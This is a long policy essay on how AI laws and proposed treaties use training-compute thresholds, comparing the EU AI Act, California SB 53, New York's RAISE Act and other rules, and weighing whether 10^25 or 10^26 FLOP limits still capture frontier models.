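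They also pose a dilemma about definitions. If people define AGI by a system's properties, such as test scores, they learn little about its economic effects or dangers when it is reached. If they define it by its effects, such as the share of work it performs, they can recognise it only after those effects have occurred. The history of the OpenAI clause fits this rather well. The charter defined AGI by ability, in wording nobody could apply, while the reported profit test measured effects and would have been settled years late, if at all.

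The argument is strongest against AGI as an economic milestone. It is weaker against superintelligence as a danger, because the people who want a ban fear a system that acts on its own, possibly before its developer has sold it to anyone. If they are right, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would offer little protection.

Supporters of a ban can also reply that a prohibition has to name what it prohibits. A treaty that banned only training runs above a certain size would give governments no agreed reason for that threshold, and no basis for objecting to a superintelligence built with a smaller run. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by defining a chemical weapon broadly, according to the purpose for which someone holds a toxic chemical. It also lists particular chemicals that states must declare and inspectors can check, but a poison missing from the lists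 is still illegal as a weapon.

This seems the best use for a term like superintelligence. The term can state a ban's purpose and cover evasions that the drafters did not foresee, while a countable measure determines who has to file reports. The broad definition would be harder to enforce on its own than the chemical one, though, because chemists can identify a nerve agent in a laboratory and nobody has an equivalent test for superintelligence.

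### Treaty drafts that count operations

Most drafts of international agreements against superintelligence rely on compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling the most advanced AI. Four leave the threshold open because they are mainly about verification. The other four would make training illegal above strict limits, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

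Scher and colleagues set the lowest limit in their 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The two highest are in *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, both from 2025. Some of the drafts add a lower threshold for licensing or monitoring, and a separate cap on processing speed.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licensing or monitoring above | Processing speed banned above |
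|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No figure |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 per second |

The limits in the four drafts differ by as much as a factor of a thousand. Two of the drafts would have banned GPT-4, released in 2023, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for new models. They would also ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, so that developers could not avoid the limit by improving an old model.

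Nobody seriously thinks GPT-4 was a superintelligence, so the lower limits include a very wide safety margin. They would also cover systems unrelated to the danger. The European Commission's examples of narrow models included a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP. A weather model trained with slightly more compute would exceed the strictest limit unless the treaty exempted it. To write that exemption, the drafters would need some way to specify that a weather model is narrow.

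A low limit is also harder to enforce because smaller sites are easier to hide. Inspectors can monitor the chips they know about, but finding hidden ones is difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip for AI. A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling units at a 1,000-chip site resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

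An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 1,000 chips, too few for the classifier to find, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Even 10,000 chips would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27. A treaty limit of 10^27 FLOP therefore looks enforceable by satellite against anyone who isn't trying hard to hide, but a limit of 10^24 does not.

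Deliberate concealment makes the higher limit less secure too. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, and a site with 100,000 chips would reach 10^27 in under ten months. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

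These figures are rough. The 10-megawatt limit is based on one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites. The search would get easier over time if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, because only chips made before the treaty began could then be hidden.

The treaty would also weaken over time, because better training methods let developers build equally capable systems with less compute. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to ban the same systems, and each reduction would bring it closer to the range where inspectors cannot find violators.

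Someone would also have to decide how far to lower the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, co-written by Koopmanschap, suggests that an expert panel revise it using a broad set of capability tests. The panel would lower the limit when a new model matched an earlier one's results with less compute. If the new model used a quarter of the compute, for example, a limit of 10^25 might fall to 2.5 × 10^24.

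The panel would therefore still need to measure breadth, but only to compare one model with another. That is much easier than deciding whether either is AGI, and Fourati's results suggest that such rankings stay fairly stable under different ways of scoring. The proposal leaves open which tests the panel should use, and its backers would add a substantial safety margin until testing improves.

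## How does a training-compute trigger work?

A training-compute trigger compares the amount of arithmetic that went into a model with a number in the law. For an ordinary language model, a one-line formula gives a good estimate of that amount:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

During training, the model processes a token and predicts the next one, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

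Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and below California's threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would pass the EU's threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and California's after about 42 trillion.

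The formula is for models that use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of them, and for those the developer multiplies by the number in use. The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, the Commission puts the top speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that the chips reach half of that speed during training. At that rate, 16,000 H100s would need about 53 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model.

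### The 2023 order and the EU presumption

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Companies had to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations counted, a developer could not avoid the rule by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

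The order set a second threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data such as DNA or proteins. Specialised biology models are much smaller than chatbots, and one might help to design a pathogen even if it could not write ordinary text. A model with 5 billion parameters would have crossed the lower threshold of 10^23 operations after training on about 3.3 trillion tokens. This threshold did not depend on whether a model was general, but it did depend on whether its data was "primarily" biological, a word the order did not define. A general model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 5 percent of them biological, would have faced only the higher threshold despite training on 750 billion biological tokens.

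President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok 3, released the following month, was the first model on the market to pass 10^26, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The three US state laws that followed all use 10^26, but none sets a separate threshold for biology.

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that it has these capabilities. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A provider may learn this before training starts, because the Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before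 the main training run. The notification gives the compute figure to two significant digits and explains how the provider calculated it.

The provider can use the same notification to argue that its model is an exception. It has to supply evidence, such as test results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission will not accept an argument based on safeguards, because it still counts a risk that a company has to control as a risk. The extra duties apply until the day the provider hears that the Commission has accepted its argument.

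The 400-billion-parameter model would have been close to the most advanced models in 2024, but by late 2026 its provider could plausibly show that it had fallen well behind. The European Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, so this argument might succeed even though the model's training compute is 3.6 times the threshold. Officials would have to compare the model's abilities with those of its rivals, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary, though they would do this only for providers that ask.

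The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider must then wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

### Three states, South Korea and a federal draft

California's SB 53 has no such exceptions in either direction. It covers every foundation model (a term whose definition includes a test of breadth) trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if the model turns out to be weak. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, and must publish a short transparency report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk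 and send the state summaries of its risk assessments.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally used a different trigger. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train. It also covered cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The minimum cost for those models was $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra, a legal publishing site. The Act defined a large developer by how much it spent on compute, regardless of revenue.

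According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments of March 2026 removed the cost floor and the distillation rule and adopted California's definitions almost word for word. The cost floor would probably have worked less well over time, because a fall in rental prices could have exempted a model without any change to the model itself. On the Commission's assumptions, 10^26 operations take about 56 million hours of H100 time, which costs $112 million at $2 an hour, just over the floor, but $84 million at $1.50. Removing the distillation rule is harder to defend, because the rule addressed a real way around the threshold.

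Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when it enacted SB 315. The law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, but unlike the other two states' laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits start in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

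South Korea's AI Basic Act also bases its main safety duties on cumulative training compute. A government decree sets the threshold, currently 10^26 operations, so ministers can change it without going back to parliament.

| Law | Training compute | Money condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
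| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25, as a presumption | None | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million | Amended March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
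| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | None | In force since January 2026 |

A bipartisan discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would put the same 10^26 definition into federal law. That would affect California even if Congress did not override the state's law, SB 53. When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it must align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as the state law's purposes allow.

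### What counts toward the total

No agreed standard for measuring training compute existed when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared. Published estimates usually covered only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. They left out later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success.

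SB 53 counts the compute used in later training stages as well as in pre-training. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The usual convention counts only pre-training, which would put the model below California's threshold of 10^26. Under SB 53 the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered. New York copied the rule, and the law firm Cooley warns developers that later training could push a model over the threshold even if the original run stayed below it.

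The EU's guidelines go much further than the statutes. The European Commission says a provider should, in principle, count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute spent on generating private synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another), even for samples the provider discards. If a company generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute spent on safety testing, failed experiments and the training of any larger model that it distilled.

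The rules for counting compute can determine whether the law covers a model. Generating text requires only the prediction step, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that writes 5 trillion tokens of training data therefore uses about 10^25 operations. A much smaller model trained on that text would be at the EU's threshold for systemic risk before its own training began, although the compute used to train the larger model would not count.

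The Commission also excludes synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public text. Read literally, this exclusion lets a company lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so a Californian developer must decide for itself whether generating it was part of "the original training run".

### When one company modifies another's model

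Under the EU's guidelines, a business that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens of customer-service transcripts would take 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the original compute.

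The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute because the same extra data takes more compute to learn from in a larger model. A fixed number would cover small changes to large models and miss big changes to small ones. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today, and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold becomes a third of the relevant legal cutoff. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company modifying the 400-billion-parameter model without knowing its training compute would reach the threshold with roughly a quarter of the compute it would otherwise need. The rule can thus be applied even when the original developer keeps the figure secret, but the company modifying the model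 faces a stricter limit.

California has no equivalent, though SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. SB 53 adds the compute from later training to that of the original run, but doesn't make clear whose original run it means. Curl (2025), who gives the Airbnb example in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the statute seems to require adding Alibaba's compute to Airbnb's. Airbnb and regulators might be unable to tell whether the total passed the threshold, because Alibaba had not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

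The definition of a frontier developer suggests the opposite. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, it covers a company that trains a frontier model only if the company "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to meet the threshold. The natural reading is that the company itself has to use 10^26 operations. Otherwise those words would add very little, since every frontier model meets the threshold by definition.

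Neither reading is safe for a company to rely on without legal advice. New York's definition is nearly identical, and Cooley advises firms that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the state's law covers them. The narrower reading would exempt Airbnb, but also firms like Cursor that could build on powerful open models. California's review of the definitions would be an obvious time to recommend clearer wording.

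### The case for compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the classic argument for these thresholds. It describes training compute as the best available way to identify general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Compute correlates with what models can do and the harm they might cause, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. But the paper also calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and opposes using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. Under its scheme, crossing the threshold leads to notification and testing, and the test results inform the precautions.

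The evidence on how models improve supports this limited role. As developers add compute, along with data and parameters, a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly, but particular abilities improve less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way people score the tests. Either way, a regulator can use a compute figure to estimate roughly how capable a model will be, but can learn very little from it about what the model will be good at.

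A compute threshold also separates large developers from small ones without naming them. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, so a university laboratory or a start-up with ordinary funding will not cross that threshold by accident.

The Center for Data Innovation objects that the 10^26 threshold has no strong technical basis, and nothing in particular does happen to a model at that point. But this matters less for a filter than for a final decision, because the developer of a harmless model caught by the filter has to file some documents and run some tests, a modest cost for a company that has just spent $100 million on training. The harder problem is that harmful models may fall below the threshold, and which ones do depends on how the technology changes.

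The existing laws mostly use compute as a filter. The EU lets a provider whose model exceeds the threshold argue for an exemption. The state laws don't, but they require large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess dangerous capabilities and what they do about the results, so the compute figure does not determine the precautions. The treaty drafts that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute go well beyond what Heim and Koessler defend, because compute alone would decide whether training is allowed.

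### Can a developer know in advance?

A compute trigger gives ample advance notice because developers have to budget for compute. SB 53 uses this by covering anyone who "intends to use" enough compute, so a developer cannot wait until late in training to find out that it has duties.

Later training makes this less certain, because a developer may decide months after release to put a model through another round of reinforcement learning. The European Commission therefore tells providers whose first estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring the model's total training compute for as long as they develop or sell it. The revenue condition is easier to check, since a company knows by early January whether its previous year's sales exceeded $500 million.

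It is easy to tell whether the rule covers a company that trains its own model and is far from the compute threshold. It is harder when the company is near the threshold, uses a lot of synthetic data or starts from another company's model. The EU allows a 30 percent margin of error in compute estimates, which adds some uncertainty near the threshold.

### Who has reported, and who checks?

Outsiders know little about who has reported under these laws. The 2023 order was in force for less than 15 months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the order showed that governments can run a reporting system based on compute, but that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to evade the rules. In the EU, providers with large models in training had to notify the Commission within two weeks of 2 August 2025. There seems to be no public count of how many did.

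California has had its reporting system since January 2026, but SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of risk assessments from the state's public-records law. The transparency reports are public but don't identify which models are covered. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose list of required contents follows California's, includes the release date, languages and intended uses, but no compute figure. A developer can meet the requirement with an ordinary model card, which many companies already publish with new models, so a reader who finds one cannot tell whether the company had to publish it.

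New York will improve on this in 2027 by requiring large frontier developers to file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it at least every two years and share the office's costs. The regulator will publish a list of those that file, so a rival or a journalist could notice a missing name. Illinois will require a similar statement starting in January 2027. Neither requirement applies to frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue. New York's penalty clause also names only large developers, although smaller ones must publish transparency reports and report incidents too.

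A missing name would be a reason to ask questions, but the state would need the compute figure to prove that a company had broken the law. Outsiders can apply the formula when a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, but the leading companies often keep these secret. Reinforcement learning makes outside estimates less reliable. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out that some models that reason well used relatively little compute for reinforcement learning, so good test scores do not show how much training a model had. It is also unclear which parts of the process an outsider should count.

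Illinois's auditors could look at a company's internal records, but only companies that accept they are covered will hire them. The EU is better placed because providers of general-purpose models must keep records of the computing resources and energy they used in training, and the AI Office can ask for them. Officials can compare the two figures to catch a careless false claim, since a company that understated its compute would also have to explain its electricity use.

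Cloud companies hold better evidence because they already record which chips a customer rented and for how long, for billing. A bill for 20 million H100 hours would imply about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the speed the Commission assumes. Even at the chips' maximum speed, the total would be about 7 × 10^25, so a regulator could rule out that the training crossed California's threshold without knowing how efficient it was. The total could be higher if the developer used lower-precision arithmetic, which runs faster on the same chips and which the Commission counts the same way.

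*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates checks on cloud records as possible today and describes software that can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Those results come from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a customer who disguises the work. Bills from one cloud company also omit anything the developer trained elsewhere or on its own machines, a large gap because the biggest developers own data centres. Chips with tamper-proof counters could fill that gap, but they would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common.

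Until then, the developer's own staff are the people most likely to expose a false figure. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 53's protections for employees who report violations apply only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules the training runs and knows the total compute might not qualify. New York's original Act also protected employees, but the March 2026 amendments removed those protections.

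## Do compute thresholds still catch the right models?

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. Developers usually keep these figures secret, so this is the strongest evidence yet that a 10^26 threshold misses models it was meant to catch.

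### What follows for the 10^26 laws

Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer under California's SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough. McCandlish said "most", which leaves room for exceptions. The commentator Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models took more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too.

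But SB 53's duties cover only a frontier developer's frontier models. If Anthropic released a leading model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the law would not require a transparency report for it, though the company might publish one anyway. A rival that kept all its models below the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable those models were. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold had already left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. But in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the break-in reportable in the EU.

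McCandlish did not name the models. Nesov guesses that they include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5. He estimates that the Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters at a time and were trained on about 60 tokens for each of those parameters. That comes to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula.

In a follow-up that backslashN relays, McCandlish said the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. It is unclear whether the figure also includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts and SB 53 does not mention. The newsletter issue *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on data that other models generated. If California counted compute as the EU does, some Claude models might move above 10^26.

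Anthropic had already told the academic Ethan Mollick in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, as Willison recorded. At $2 per hour for an H100 chip, $30 million buys about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. Its later models became much more capable, but most of those released in 2026 still didn't reach the threshold.

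### Better training methods

The legal threshold is fixed, but the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling as model designs, data and training procedures improve. If a new method makes each operation three times as useful, a run of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP produces a model that would previously have taken 10^26 FLOP.

Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by a factor of roughly three. He considers the case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer with the new methods could then match it with about 10^26 FLOP, right at the threshold. If methods improved threefold every year, the same ability would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years and less than 4 × 10^24 in three.

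Those numbers are speculative, and outsiders have little to check them against. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did not want to help other developers move faster. McCandlish thinks progress could speed up further as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

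Reinforcement learning shows the problem more clearly. On the same day as McCandlish's disclosure, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. A Japanese summary of the response, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on a general index of capability.

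| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but it scored 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These figures concern loss, not compute, so they do not directly show that compute thresholds fail. SB 53 also counts operations used for reinforcement learning, which a limit on pre-training loss would miss. But the law counts every operation equally, and an operation used for reinforcement learning may add far more ability than one used for further pre-training. Two models with the same total under the law can therefore differ a lot in what they can do.

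### Small models trained by large ones

Distillation gives a smaller model some of the benefit of a large training run without repeating the run. A developer trains a large model, or gets access to someone else's, and has it write answers, explanations or worked solutions. The smaller model trains on these and can pick up much of the larger one's behaviour, because they are far more useful training material than ordinary web text.

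Suppose a company trains a model with 2 trillion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That model then generates 5 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens used to train a second model, which has 200 billion parameters. Training the second model takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and generating the synthetic text takes another 2 × 10^25. Even if a regulator counts both, the total of 4.4 × 10^25 is less than half of California's threshold, but well above the EU's 10^25.

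New York's original rule on distilled models, which the state has since dropped, would have covered the second model. Training that model would cost about $27 million at $2 an hour, far more than the rule's $5 million minimum.

The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to derive a cheaper model from a strong one, including pruning, which removes parameters, and quantization, which stores them less precisely. All of these techniques still require someone to train the strong model first. That supports Transformer's 2024 defence of compute thresholds, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which argued that new dangers would probably appear first in the models with the most training compute.

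On that view, a law that covers only the large model still gives regulators some warning about what the small one will be able to do. The warning helps less if the small model's developer is a different company with no duty to test it. The defence fails when training methods improve, because a developer that needs less compute can build a model with a new ability before anyone crosses the threshold.

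### Compute spent after training

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, and more of it can produce better results. A user can have a model reason at length before it answers, or have it attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. Neither method changes the total compute used to train the model.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary code, and found that none bases a duty on inference compute. The US state laws also count only training compute, as Orrick explains for SB 53 in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

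Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model can sample repeatedly or reason for longer. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Making up for less training this way works best when someone can easily check the attempts, for example by running code, and less well when nobody can tell which of many answers is right.

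The extra computation can be cheap. A model with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^11 operations to write a token. A hundred attempts of a million tokens each would take 4 × 10^19 operations, or about 22 hours on one H100 at half its top speed, which costs roughly $45. The actual cost would be higher because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text, but still tiny compared with the cost of training.

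Legislators could not fix this by adding inference to the training total. If the same model generated 10 trillion tokens a day for its users, it would use 10^26 operations in 25 days without becoming any more capable. The relevant measure is how much computation someone can devote to a single task. A law could require developers to test their models with a large amount of computation per task, but it would first need another way to choose which models to test.

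Ansari also rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules at the inference stage, and found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to evade the rules. Ansari still considers training compute useful as a first screen.

### How many models will exceed 10^26?

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models as companies spend more on training and chips improve. Epoch AI projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. "Notable" means that a model was state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important.

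No newer count seems to be available, and the Center for Data Innovation was still citing these projections in August 2026. McCandlish's disclosure gives reason to suspect the projections are too high for 2026. Outsiders often have to rely on indirect evidence. For example, to find models above 10^25 from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI looked for test scores that matched those of models known to exceed that level. As training becomes more efficient, a high score becomes weaker evidence of a large training run.

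Even if the projections are right, the 200 models could come from just ten companies, if each released five a year for four years. The states' revenue condition would also exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties.

The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a compliance tax and worries that it makes a special regime for exceptional models less targeted. How much this matters depends on the duties. At present, a small developer above California's threshold has only light reporting duties. But in November 2026 the Governor of California released recommendations for state standards and independent testing throughout training and deployment. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with legislators on them from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the recommendations become law, covering a harmless model by mistake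 will burden its developer much more.

### The dispute over 10^25

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish says the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. In October the venture capitalist David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. He wrote in a post that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

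A lower threshold would cover more companies' models. The estimates below assume H100 chips running at half their top speed and costing $2 an hour each. The forecast for 10^25 comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), published by the research organisation GovAI.

| Threshold | Chip time | Approximate cost | Forecast number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 5.6 million hours | $11 million | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
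| 10^26 FLOP | 56 million hours | $112 million | More than 200 by the start of 2030 |

Many start-ups can raise $11 million, so Sacks is right that a 10^25 threshold would eventually reach beyond the leading laboratories. His phrase "most of Silicon Valley" is much harder to support, because most start-ups that use AI pay for access to someone else's model or fine-tune one rather than train a large model from scratch.

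Fine-tuning could still bring many start-ups within the law if the drafters copied SB 53's unclear rule on whose compute counts. A start-up that adapted an open model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be safely below a threshold of 10^26. Whether it exceeded a threshold of 10^25 would depend on whether the law added the original developer's compute to the start-up's. The bill could prevent this by counting only a company's own compute, or by exempting companies below a certain size. With a revenue floor like SB 53's, few start-ups would have the heavier duties at either threshold.

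Michigan's House Bill 4668 would spare small companies by using spending thresholds instead of compute thresholds. It would cover companies that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

Anthropic has a good case that a 10^25 threshold would catch models that a 10^26 threshold misses. The rough estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2.7 × 10^25) and the Opus 4 models (7 × 10^25) fall between the two. McCandlish also says, as 凤凰网 reports, that the change may affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures, so nobody outside can confirm this.

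The claim could be true of the number of models but misleading about the burden. Anthropic already has staff who write safety frameworks and test models, so covering another Claude model adds fairly little work. A start-up covered by the law for the first time would have to build all of that from nothing. In November, a varied group of critics, including Steven Pinker and Nate Soares, signed a statement accusing Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", Hashim and colleagues reported.

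A threshold of 10^25 with a revenue floor looks better than 10^26 as a first filter, but if training methods improved threefold a year, they would cancel out the tenfold reduction in about two years. The EU is better prepared for this because Article 51(3) of its AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware become more efficient, whereas California's technology department can only recommend a change to legislators.

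### Comparing a model with the frontier

Legislators need to lower a fixed compute threshold to keep covering models of a given ability, but raise it to keep the number of covered models small. A relative definition compares each model with others of its time, so it doesn't require a fixed number.

Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read literally, this could exclude a model only slightly behind the leader, so officials have to decide how close a model must be. A company that starts training in January for release in the autumn also doesn't know what its rivals will have released by then. The EU limits this uncertainty by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which leaves the comparison for disputed cases.

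In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a general-purpose system counts as frontier if it trails the best systems by a year or less. This gives developers more notice than Article 3(64), because a new model is compared with the best system of a year earlier. If training and testing take less than a year, that system already exists when the developer starts. The developer therefore knows what level of performance would make its model a frontier system, but not how well the model will perform.

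Models released within a year of each other can differ widely in ability. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, and they scored 22 points apart on the index Kaplan used. *Frontier AI Auditing* partly allows for this by recommending a basic level of audit for frontier systems generally and a stricter one for the companies closest to the state of the art.

The definition also needs an agreed way to measure performance. A model could be six months behind in hacking and two years behind in everything else, and someone would have to decide whether one strong area is enough. If unreleased models count as the state of the art, other companies would not know what they are being compared with, but excluding those models would make the legal frontier lag behind the real one.

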